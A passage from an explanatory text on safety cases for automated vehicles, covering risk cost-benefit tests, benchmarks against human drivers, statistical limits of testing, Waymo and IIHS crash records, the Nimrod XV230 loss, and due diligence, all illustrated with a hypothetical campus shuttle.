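Suppose the shuttles would seriously injure one pedestrian per 5 million km, and a second sensor would reduce this to one per 10 million km. (Demonstrating such low rates is a separate problem.) Over ten years the fleet covers 4.8 million km, so the sensor would reduce the expected number of serious injuries from 0.96 to 0.48.

To compare this with the cost of the sensor, the company needs a monetary value for preventing a serious injury. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB* gives an average of £271,003 for Great Britain at 2023 prices. Most of this is for pain, grief and suffering, and the rest is for lost output and medical costs. The Department for Transport's *Road safety statistics* include a table of such values, and a real safety case should use the latest edition. The benefit of the sensor is therefore 0.48 × £271,003, or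 about £130,000.

| Ten-year cost for the fleet | Cost divided by benefit | Ordinary cost-benefit test | Gross disproportion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60,000 | 0.5 | Fit the sensor | Fit the sensor |
| £200,000 | 1.5 | Leave it out | Probably fit it |
| £1 million | 7.7 | Leave it out | Probably leave it out |

At £60,000, or £5,000 per shuttle, the sensor costs less than the harm it prevents, so the company must fit it. At £1 million, the cost is nearly eight times the benefit. That is probably grossly disproportionate for such a low risk to the public, so the test wouldn't require the sensor. The two tests differ at a price such as £200,000, where the company would have to pay more than the calculated benefit.

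The £1 million answer is less certain than it looks because the calculation left out deaths. If the sensor also halves the death rate of one per 50 million km, it prevents 0.048 expected deaths over the ten years. At Transport Scotland's average of £2,411,659 per death, this adds about £116,000 to the benefit and lowers the ratio from 7.7 to about 4. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* recommends checking how much an appraisal's result depends on the values used, since the estimates are very uncertain.

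A second sensor may also cause harm. If it raises more false alarms, the shuttles will brake hard more often and standing passengers may fall. HSE would treat this as a separate hazard, which the company must also reduce as far as reasonably practicable. If the risk of falls is still greater than the risk to pedestrians that the sensor removes, the company shouldn't fit it.

A company that rejects the sensor for the whole fleet should still consider a cheaper measure at the worst spot, because HSE expects companies to check whether something too expensive to use everywhere is practicable in particular places. Suppose half the serious injuries would happen at one crossing, and a fixed sensor costing £80,000 would prevent half of those. It would prevent 0.24 injuries, a benefit worth about £65,000. Because the cost is only about 1.2 times the benefit, the company would probably have to install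 it.

### Benchmarks from human driving

Developers can use reasonable practicability to decide when to stop adding precautions, but not whether the vehicle should be on the road at all, and HSE's numerical limits come from industrial safety. Developers and legislators have therefore looked for benchmarks in driving itself.

One criterion is a *positive risk balance*, which means that automated vehicles cause less harm overall than human drivers would. In its 2017 report, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition for licensing such vehicles. The criterion is appealing because it would be odd to ban a technology that saves lives for not saving everyone. But whether automated vehicles meet it depends heavily on which human driving they are compared with.

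The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* for 2024 gives 72 casualties per billion vehicle miles on motorways and 675 on urban roads. The average across all roads works out at about 378. An automated motorway lorry with 200 casualties per billion miles would be safer than that average, but nearly three times as dangerous as the traffic around it. The comparison can also make automated vehicles look more dangerous than they are, because police never learn of a considerable proportion of non-fatal injuries, while the operator of an automated fleet may record every minor collision.

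Average driving is also a modest standard, because it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Police cited distraction or impairment in 34% of the fatal collisions in 2024 for which the report analyses contributing factors. An autonomous system could beat the average mainly because it doesn't drive drunk, and still make mistakes that a sober driver wouldn't make.

The *competent and careful driver* benchmark deals with this by comparing the vehicle with a driver who is paying attention and knows how to drive. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines it with a positive risk balance. It requires the government to frame its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety is better with these vehicles than without them.

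This benchmark also applies to a single encounter. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 11 metres ahead of a campus shuttle travelling at 25 km/h. The shuttle needs about 11.5 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at roughly 6 km/h. A careful driver might take a full second to react, twice as long as the shuttle, but could then brake at 7 m/s² and stop after about 10.4 metres. The shuttle does worse than the driver here, however good the shuttles' overall record is. The developers might reasonably answer that braking so hard would throw standing passengers to the floor, but this also suggests that the shuttle should approach such places more slowly, as a careful driver would.

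A third benchmark is the *absence of unreasonable risk*. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in cars, defines safety this way and bases its definition of unreasonable risk on society's moral concepts. This covers considerations that a count of injuries misses, but it sets no threshold. The University of York's *Making the case for safety. Assurance strategies for automated driving systems* (2020) accepts that the tolerable residual risk may differ between hazards, depending on the law and on how society perceives the risk. For example, HSE says people are more averse to one accident that kills ten than to ten accidents that kill one each.

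### Using several criteria together

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has the overall goal of avoiding unreasonable risk and uses more specific criteria to decide whether it has met that goal. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favaro and colleagues at Waymo, groups hazards into three layers: those from the vehicle's architecture, such as a failed sensor; those from its behaviour in traffic; and those that arise in service, such as passengers needing help when a car gets stuck.

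Some of the criteria concern totals, such as the predicted rate of collisions at each level of severity. Others concern how the vehicle handles particular events. In its collision avoidance tests, Waymo puts the software into simulated conflicts and compares its performance with that of a model driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road. The criteria for totals correspond roughly to the positive risk balance standard, and the comparison with the model driver corresponds roughly to the competent and careful driver standard. A release could fail because it handles one type of conflict badly, even if Waymo predicts fewer injuries overall.

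The follow-up by Favaro and colleagues, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), applies this approach to the approval of each new software release. It treats approval as an assessment of the release's residual risk and discusses who should make the decision. Using several criteria makes a specific weakness harder to hide behind a good average. But outsiders still can't tell from this how strict each criterion is, and a company that sets its own thresholds can set them too low.

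### A system that is safer on average

The benchmarks can conflict on the campus. Suppose the shuttles replace minibuses whose drivers would kill one pedestrian per 25 million km, twice the shuttles' rate. The 5,000 people who walk on the campus share the minibuses' risk equally, and each has a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 260,000. The shuttles halve the expected number of deaths, but half of the remaining risk falls on 40 dialysis patients who cross the route in wheelchairs several times a week, because the detector's training pictures contained few wheelchairs.

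Each of these patients now has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of dying each year, roughly thirty times what it was with the minibuses. The risk to everyone else falls by about three quarters.

The service still has a positive risk balance, since it would kill about one person a century, compared with two for the minibuses. But the risk to the patients exceeds HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000. The service also does worse than a careful driver, who would have no special difficulty seeing a wheelchair. Whether the risk is "unreasonable" depends on moral judgement, although most people would probably object to a hospital transport service that is especially dangerous to its sickest patients.

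If the second sensor, at £1 million, were the only way to detect wheelchairs reliably, the company couldn't reject the cost as grossly disproportionate and keep running the service, because it must reduce any risk above the limit or stop. There would probably be cheaper remedies, such as collecting more pictures of wheelchairs or moving the route away from the dialysis unit. But the company would look for them only if its safety case reported results for wheelchair users separately.

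### Acceptable to whom?

Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, argues that a risk can be acceptable only to somebody and in view of something else. He calls acceptability a social notion rather than a technical one. The people affected, or representatives they trust, should therefore take part in the decision and learn about the benefits and risks to others as well as to themselves.

In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into PRAISE, an argument pattern written in GSN. Its top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose in its intended context will be ethically acceptable. They define this to mean that nobody affected could *reasonably reject* the decision to deploy it. People may still object, but an objection defeats the claim only if it would be reasonable for someone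 who also wants an outcome that others can accept.

Three lower-level arguments deal with benefits, unjustified harm and constraints on people's autonomy. Each produces a table showing what every group gains or bears. A fourth argument, about justice, addresses whether the distribution shown in the combined tables is fair. A principle of transparency supports all four.

In the justice argument, the developers first eliminate unacceptable combinations of roles, as in the BIG argument. They must make sure that no group bears only risk, compensate any group whose benefit is minimal, and avoid unduly constraining the autonomy of anyone who bears risk. If they can't, Porter and colleagues assume that deployment would be unacceptable.

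Next, the developers check that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. In England in 2024, 11.8% of road casualties lived in the most deprived tenth of areas and 6.8% in the least deprived tenth, according to the Department for Transport. A robotaxi service that reduced injuries among its wealthier passengers but added traffic to poorer streets could widen that difference even if total injuries fell.

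Finally, a mixed team and the affected groups, or their representatives, discuss what remains. They move back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues want the most vulnerable groups represented and an independent person, such as an ethicist, present so that the richest participants don't dominate.

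The PRAISE pattern includes a claim that people whose autonomy is at stake can give informed consent or opt out, which is hard to support for pedestrians who never agreed to a trial. In Porter and colleagues' example, robotaxis carry passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. A passenger can opt out by taking another taxi, but a resident would have to avoid the streets around her home. Porter and colleagues suggest that where individual consent isn't feasible, it "seems acceptable" for trusted and trustworthy regulators to give it on people's behalf.

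This is the weakest step in their argument. A regulator's permission may justify imposing a risk, but it isn't the pedestrian's consent, and the claim that the regulator deserves trust needs its own evidence. But nobody asks pedestrians to consent to human learner drivers either. They accept the practice, if they do, because the rules limit the danger and because most of them benefit from a society where people can learn to drive.

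The rules on benefits give pedestrians more protection than the rule on consent. During a trial, passengers and the company may benefit immediately, while pedestrians can only hope for safer streets later. Porter and colleagues endorse the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits. On a strict reading, the city couldn't approve the trial until pedestrians received something definite, such as better crossings. It might also have to change the streets for those most at risk and give people nearby a way to stop or avoid a malfunctioning vehicle. These conditions are demanding, but a city council could write most of them into a permit.

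A critic may still object that engineers have no authority to settle such questions. Knowing how to calculate a stopping distance doesn't qualify anyone to decide what a dialysis patient should put up with for other people's convenience. Arranging ethical principles in a diagram doesn't make them precise, either. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that many of the quantities in their tables, including psychological harm and constraints on autonomy, have no clearly defined measures. They have applied the pattern only to the imagined robotaxis. They also leave open who counts as affected, for example whether to include the miners who extract the metals for a vehicle's electronics.

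The objection is correct about authority, but engineers make these judgements whether or not they write them down. A developer who accepts one missed pedestrian in 1,000 has decided how much risk other people will bear. Habli replies that a safety case makes such reasoning explicit, so others can ask whether the evidence is sufficient and for whom the assumptions hold. A patients' group could read the shuttles' case and ask why its results don't distinguish wheelchair users from everyone else.

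That defence works only if such a group can see the case and has some power to change the outcome. Under Context 2, "acceptably safe" means whatever the operating company and its assessors have agreed in writing. The 40 dialysis patients are not part of that agreement, so the hospital would need to include their representatives in it before the service opens.

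## How much can be justified before deployment

The calculation for the shuttles' second sensor started from a rate of one serious injury per 5 million km. Nobody has observed that rate before the service opens. The most direct way to support it would be to drive the shuttles and count the injuries, but the distance required is impractical.

### What testing alone can show

Suppose the shuttles seriously injure people at a rate of *r* per kilometre. Over *n* kilometres we would expect *r* × *n* injuries, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−*rn*). If *n* is small, even a dangerous shuttle will probably finish the test without hurting anyone. The testers therefore have to drive far enough that a shuttle at the limit would probably have injured someone. For a confidence level *C*, such a shuttle should have a chance of only 1 − *C* of getting through cleanly:

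e^(−*rn*) = 1 − *C*, which gives *n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

To support a claimed injury rate at 95% confidence, the fleet must drive about three times the claimed average distance between injuries without one, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For a rate of one serious injury per 5 million km, that is about 15 million km, which would take the fleet some 31 years at 480,000 km a year. Supporting a rate of one death per 50 million km would take over 300 years. The detector's 3,000 test encounters came from the same formula, with a limit of one miss in 1,000.

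These distances assume that the shuttles seriously injure no one. If they seriously injured one person, the company would need to drive about 24 million km, which would take 49 years. A first year without serious injuries would support only the claim that they happen less than once per 160,000 km, and that limit is about 31 times too high.

"95% confidence" means that a shuttle exactly at the limit would have had a 95% chance of failing the test. The probability that these particular shuttles meet the limit also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test, so it may not be 95%.

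The formula also rests on three assumptions. Injuries must occur independently and at a steady rate, which would be false if a fault that appears only in freezing rain affected all 12 shuttles on the same morning. The test driving must be representative, so laps of an empty campus at night would count for little. The software must also stay the same, but the company would update it many times over 31 years, and strictly speaking each new version starts with no kilometres. If the company carries the old distance over, it assumes that the update made nothing worse. The company may not know about every update. Lee and colleagues warn that when an application depends on another company's proprietary language model, that company can change the model without notice, so the version in use is no longer the one the assessors approved.

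Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this formula to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have needed to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. No company had come close to 275 million miles in 2016, but Waymo has now almost reached it.

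### What Waymo's record supports

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
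| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The counts are approximate because most are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use the standard Poisson formula for small counts and do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark. The interval for serious injuries is wide because it is based on about three crashes.

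Waymo takes its crashes from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It derives the human benchmark from police records and mileage in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's researchers described the method in a peer-reviewed journal when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*), and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

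The intervals don't cover errors in the benchmark. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to compensate. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall to about 700 crashes and the reduction to about 74%. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, so that comparison may favour the human drivers.

In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. The figure is the difference between the benchmark and the actual count, assuming at least one injured person per crash. "At least" is too strong, because chance variation in Waymo's own count alone could put the figure nearer 810, and an error in the benchmark could move it further.

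The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has made an outside check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 crash reports that companies operating driverless cars had filed between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off the public road and incidents that weren't really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, which left 736. All three then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They settled each case by majority or by discussion.

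The researchers judged 22% of the crashes to be serious enough, or possibly serious enough, to include. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers in the same areas, though with a count of 64, chance alone could put the reduction anywhere from about 59% to 75%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for humans.

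Waymo's own figures are much more favourable in two of these cities, with 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin and 90% fewer in San Francisco. The small IIHS sample may explain much of the gap in Austin. Part of the gap in San Francisco probably comes from the benchmark, because Waymo compares its cars with human driving in the dense districts where they do most of their driving, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. The IIHS researchers made their judgements independently but relied on Waymo for the mileage, and their study is a preprint that a journal has yet to accept.

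Other companies don't publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, but they cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

This evidence strongly supports the claim that Waymo's cars, on surface streets in these cities, have been involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than average human driving. It doesn't yet support a claim about deaths. RAND's 275 million miles applies to a fleet with no fatal crashes, and Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to analyse deaths separately. The record also doesn't establish that the cars are as safe as a careful and attentive driver, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. It doesn't extend to snow or to other companies' cars.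 It pools all of Waymo's software releases, so the newest one contributes only a small share of the miles.

The record also exists only because Waymo was already carrying passengers without drivers. Before a release goes on the road, Waymo argues in a safety case that the release is safe enough. It uses the record afterward to check its methods. A company with 12 shuttles and no record has to rely on the argument in its safety case.

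### How an argument reaches further than testing

Developers can often support a low accident rate by breaking it into parts that are easier to measure. Suppose the shuttles could seriously injure someone only by hitting a pedestrian who steps into their path. Video from the old minibuses shows that this happens once every 50 km. The detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 1,000, and the laser scanner fails to react to no more than one in 100. If both must fail before a shuttle hits anyone, the rate of collisions per kilometre is

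1/50 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/5,000,000

The shuttles would then meet the target even if every collision caused a serious injury. At 95% confidence, the detector needs 3,000 test encounters without a miss, and the scanner needs 300. The engineers could run these tests in weeks.

This requires a new assumption, that the scanner does as well on the people the detector misses as on everyone else. But thick fog might blind both. If the scanner fails on one in five of the people the detector misses, the shuttles will hit someone every 250,000 km, 20 times as often as the target allows. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers never assume components fail independently and instead use experiments to find out how often they fail together. The shuttles' engineers can't learn this from their 3,000 encounters, because the detector missed nobody. They would have to make the tests harder, with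 fog or dusk or a partly hidden wheelchair, until the detector started to fail, and then see how often the scanner failed too.

Simulation lets engineers test situations that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. They could send a million simulated pedestrians into a shuttle's path overnight, but those pedestrians would behave as the engineers expect. If the simulator gives the control software each person's exact position instead of a camera image, the results can support claims about braking but not about detection. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to justify the role of each type of simulation and to show why people should trust the model and the software that runs it. If engineers had to alter the vehicle's behaviour to make it work in the simulator, they need to explain why the results still apply. For the shuttles, the engineers could recreate a few hundred real track tests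 in the simulator and compare the stopping distances.

In one such study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the reconstructions being accurate and on the other people acting much as they did in the real crashes. Because the study includes only crashes that humans had, it can't reveal the ones that only a driverless car would cause. Teoh and colleagues mention a car from Cruise, another robotaxi company, that dragged a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path. Researchers working from records of ordinary crashes might never have thought to test for that.

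*Mathematical analysis* can cover every case within a model, but the property it proves may not be the one that matters. For image classifiers, researchers often prove *pointwise robustness*, which means that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture alters the classifier's answer. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this gives no evidence that the whole system is robust. A proof about one photograph of a pedestrian doesn't cover photographs of other pedestrians, or the larger pixel changes caused by rain on the lens. They see more promise in proofs about components that plan a vehicle's movements, because engineers can state what those components should do. They also recommend checking the ordinary software around a learned component, since a fault in the code that prepares the training data can spoil the model. Much of that code is in Python, for which they found no suitable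 formally based analysis tools in 2020.

Developers can use *design limits* to avoid making some claims. At 8 km/h the shuttles would stop in less than 2 metres, which would reduce the demands on the detector. Engineers can also add a *safety monitor*, a simpler system that watches the complex one and intervenes. In argument templates written for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the monitor into three guards, for the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour. On the campus, these might stop a shuttle when it starts to snow, when a camera goes dark, or when the shuttle exceeds the speed limit. The safety argument then depends on the speed limit staying in place. If staff can raise it when the service runs late, the developers have to cover that in the argument too.

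*Prior evidence* is what developers already know from earlier versions, similar vehicles or other places. If the same shuttles had driven 10 million km on other campuses without a serious injury, the company might want to count those kilometres toward its 15 million. Counting them assumes that those campuses are similar enough to the new one. The IIHS figures for Phoenix and San Francisco are a reason for caution, because the same company's cars outperformed human drivers by very different margins in the two cities.

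The company could also gather its own evidence gradually, with an attendant aboard who can stop the shuttle. Attendants reduce the risk while the engineers learn how often the shuttle makes mistakes. But the engineers must work out what would have happened without the attendant, and an attendant with nothing to do for weeks may stop paying attention. IIHS describes this loss of attention among drivers who supervise partly automated cars.

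### Doubts about the argument

Each of these steps adds an assumption, so the people who rely on the case need a way to judge how strong the whole argument is. One way is to look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish *rebutting* defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from *undercutting* defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it without showing that it is false.

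A safety case might claim that the detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 1,000. A video of it overlooking five people in wheelchairs in one afternoon would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence against the claim itself. The discovery that the 3,000 test encounters involved only 60 people would be an undercutting defeater, because the tests would no longer be adequate evidence for the claim, though it might still be true. Undercutting defeaters are easier to miss because they can exist when every test has passed and nothing has gone wrong.

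Bloomfield and colleagues suggest looking for defeaters by going through common sources of doubt, such as an untreated hazard, the writers' bias or tests that cover too little. They also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. While developing their templates, they held two workshops where people from the Ministry of Defence and specialists from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters. When the writers of a case find a defeater, they add evidence or claims to answer it or weaken the original claim. If the engineers can't find enough wheelchair users for a fair test, they might claim only that the shuttles are safe on the parts of the route that the dialysis patients don't cross.

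Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for doubts central to *Assurance 2.0*, an approach they set out in *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020) and developed in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). They want the justification for a claim to be *indefeasible*, meaning that its writers have looked hard enough for doubts to be confident that no new information would change the decision. This standard is demanding, since a case can be well supported by everything its writers know and still fail to meet it because of something they could have found out.

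Bloomfield and Rushby assess a case from three perspectives. From the positive perspective, they ask whether the argument would be a logically sound proof if all the evidence were accepted. For that, the writers must state whatever each step relies on as a *side-claim*. The step from the detector's tests to its performance in service, for example, needs a side-claim that the test encounters resemble real ones. From the negative perspective, they examine which defeaters the writers investigated and how the writers resolved them. The third perspective covers *residual doubts*, which the writers couldn't resolve and consciously accepted. The writers record all of this so that a reviewer can disagree.

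They also want evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite. If the detector misses one person in 10,000, it has a 74% chance of missing no one in 3,000 independent encounters. If it misses one in 500, the chance is about 0.25%. A clean result is roughly 300 times as likely with the better detector, so it is strong evidence for the lower miss rate. But if nobody in the tests used a wheelchair, a detector that recognises wheelchairs and one that doesn't would be equally likely to pass, so passing would not be evidence that the detector recognises them.

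Some researchers go further and calculate how confident one can be in the whole argument. The simplest method is to estimate the probability that each assumption is true and multiply these probabilities. The branch of the shuttles' argument that ends in Solution 1 relies on seven assumptions. If each is 95% certain and they are independent, the probability that all seven hold is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. More elaborate methods use Bayesian networks, which represent how claims depend on one another, or keep a separate score for ignorance.

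A calculation like this can correct people's intuition, since most readers would probably guess that seven well-supported assumptions give a figure higher than 70%. But the 95% is a guess, and small changes in it compound over a large case. The assumptions also aren't independent, because an engineer who was careless about one is more likely to have been careless about the others. Worse, leaving out an assumption raises the score even though it weakens the case. If the writers forget the assumption that pedestrians are in view from 15 metres, the score rises to 74%.

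In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined the published methods. They found that proponents usually supported a method with an example in which its answer looked plausible, and rarely with a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. They then constructed examples in which the methods gave implausible answers. They concluded that nobody should use the resulting confidence figures as part of the basis for approving a critical system until the methods have been validated further.

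Bloomfield and colleagues likewise treat the "calculus of confidence" as a research topic. In many situations, they expect the writers of an assurance case to deal with defeaters one by one until none is a significant source of doubt, and then to call the confidence "adequate". This avoids false precision but relies heavily on the judgement of whoever decides that a doubt is no longer significant.

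### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, minutes after refuelling in the air. It exploded before the crew could reach Kandahar airfield, killing all 14 people aboard.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, published his independent review, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009. He concluded that fuel had most likely escaped into a bay beside the right wing and ignited on a duct carrying very hot air. The danger had been in the design for decades. The aircraft's builders had put hot ducts close to fuel pipes, and later modifications, including air-to-air refuelling equipment, had made the arrangement more dangerous.

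The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team drew up the safety case between 2001 and 2005. It was the best opportunity to find the danger. But according to Haddon-Cave, they assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and didn't make this clear to its customer when it presented the work as complete. Haddon-Cave thought that if BAE Systems and the Nimrod team had prepared the case with proper care, they would have found and dealt with the fire risk, and XV230 would not have been lost.

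The project also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading BAE's reports. In November 2004, while the case was still in preparation, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. He thought this should have alerted everyone involved to the danger.

Thirty years of flying was real evidence, but it was too weak to support the conclusion people drew from it. The fleet was small, its equipment had changed, and a rare combination of leaking fuel and exposed hot metal could easily go three decades without causing a fire. Applying the formula for failure-free driving would have shown the same problem. The case also looked complete because it had a structure, a long list of hazards and an independent adviser's approval, but many of the hazards were unresolved, which readers could discover only by opening the individual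 entries.

### Does arguing for safety encourage bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks failures like this come partly from the idea of a safety case itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, a tendency known as *confirmation bias*. In traditional hazard analysis, by contrast, analysts try to show that the system is unsafe and how it could cause an accident, so that the designers can prevent it.

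The incentives make the bias worse. The shuttles' engineers know from the first day that the top claim has to be "the shuttles are acceptably safe", and that their company gets no income until an assessor accepts it. An engineer who finds a new hazard three weeks before the opening creates work for everyone and delays the service. Even an honest team can therefore stop looking for hazards a little too early.

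Defenders of safety cases can answer that a proper case already contains the analysis Leveson wants. The York method does require developers to search for hazardous scenarios and failures before they argue that they have controlled them, but the same developers decide when the search is finished. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this problem and require the writers of the case to search for defeaters, so that a reviewer can see which doubts they investigated. The list of defeaters can also become a formality, because a team that wants to look self-critical can record only the doubts it knows how to answer.

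In an independent review, people who gain nothing from a favourable answer search for weaknesses in the safety case. They need access to the raw evidence, enough time to read it and the power to delay the service. QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser, but the title made no difference. A hospital could instead pay a second team to write a case against the shuttles, and judge that team by the serious weaknesses it finds.

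Haddon-Cave recommended renaming the safety case a "risk case", so that its writers would concentrate on what could go wrong. He wanted it to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. He also wanted the people who know and operate the system to write it. A ten-page case that the shuttles' supervisors have read is more likely to expose a false assumption than a thousand pages from a consultant. But shortening a case can remove the detail a reviewer needs, so the underlying records have to remain available.

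Knowing more about the effects of these remedies would make it easier to choose among them. Leveson complained in 2011 that most papers on safety cases gave opinions or instructions and no data on whether the cases worked. An experiment could provide that data, whereas industry surveys and accident investigations can't show what the same reviewers would have decided without a case. Researchers would give two groups of reviewers the same evidence about a system with several known flaws, presented to one group as a safety case and to the other as ordinary test reports. They would count the flaws each group found and measure how confident its members were. A third group could receive the safety case with a list of defeaters. If the reviewers given a safety case were more confident than those given test reports but found no more flaws, Leveson's objection would be much harder to answer.

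### What "justified in advance" can mean

Before the service opens, the operating company can give good reasons to expect that the shuttles will seriously injure fewer than one person per 5 million km, but it can't show this in the way it can show that they weigh less than 3 tonnes. Its reasons rest on the evidence available on a given date and apply under stated conditions. A careful version of the claim might be that the evidence available on 1 March supports a rate of no more than one serious injury per 5 million km for shuttles running software version 4.2 on the campus route, without snow or ice and at no more than 25 km/h, provided that the detector and the laser scanner rarely fail together.

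This claim is weaker than "the shuttles are safe", but anyone can see what would invalidate it. It doesn't cover version 4.3 until somebody has shown that the old evidence still applies. If an experiment shows that fog blinds both sensors, the calculation no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt.

The company can also work out beforehand which events in service would contradict the claim. If the true rate is one serious injury per 5 million km, the chance of at least one in the first year is about 9%. One injury would therefore not refute the claim, but the company should find out how it happened. The chance of two or more is about 1 in 230, so after a second injury the company should withdraw the claim and stop the service.

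It may not have to wait that long. If a pedestrian steps out every 50 km, the shuttles will have about 9,600 such encounters in the first year. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 should miss about ten of these pedestrians, and the laser scanner should stop the shuttle in nearly all of those cases. If the logs show 30 misses by the end of the year, Goal 4 is almost certainly false, even if the scanner has prevented every collision.

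## Due diligence and its weight in law

Suppose a shuttle seriously injures a patient in a wheelchair eight months after the service opens. To find out whether the company did its job, an investigator would have to look at what people did before the collision, because the injury alone doesn't settle that. A single injury also doesn't refute the company's claim about how rare such injuries would be.

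*Due diligence* means doing what others could reasonably ask of someone in a given role to find and reduce risk. It describes how people acted, and a fair judge assesses it by what they knew, or could have found out, at the time.

A safe outcome is weak evidence of diligence. A company that never tested its shuttles' detector on wheelchair users might still operate for a year without hurting anyone. Even if the shuttles seriously injured someone once every 500,000 km on average, ten times as often as the company claimed, they would have about a 38% chance of covering the first year's 480,000 km without a serious injury.

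*Compliance* means meeting the requirements of a law or standard, and people can comply without being diligent. Suppose a standard requires tests with the sun low in the sky, and the engineers run all of them. The hospital then opens a glass-fronted ward that reflects the afternoon sun into the cameras. An engineer notices but does nothing, because the standard doesn't mention reflections. Diligent engineers may also depart from a standard. If it calls for a line-by-line code review, which reveals little about a neural network, they might test the network on rare cases instead. Ryan Conmy and colleagues note that safety engineers commonly justify such departures when a required activity is irrelevant or something else makes up for it.

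A good record can also mislead. A consultant could produce an immaculate hazard log the week before the assessor arrives, and the Nimrod's safety case looked orderly too. Conversely, a technician who notices that a camera has slipped, checks the other 11 shuttles and realigns two more has been diligent even if she writes nothing down.

A small team could have been diligent even if it departed from a standard for a good reason, kept poor notes, and had an accident that nobody could reasonably have prevented. But its members would struggle to convince anyone that they had been diligent, which is one reason to write a safety case.

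### The argument from residual risk

Ryan Conmy and colleagues want a safety case to show diligence in advance, so that engineers have a defensible position if there is an accident. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every autonomous system keeps some residual risk, however well people build and run it.
2. It is reasonable to ask people in a given role only for risk reduction that is practicable and proportionate.
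3. The safety case shows that they reduced the risk that far.
4. An accident that arises from the residual risk therefore doesn't by itself make them blameworthy.

The conclusion is attractive because blame would otherwise depend on luck. Suppose two equally careful teams build identical shuttles for two hospitals, and one shuttle hits somebody who steps out from behind a van. It would be unfair to blame only the team that built that shuttle, since both took the same risk for the same reasons.

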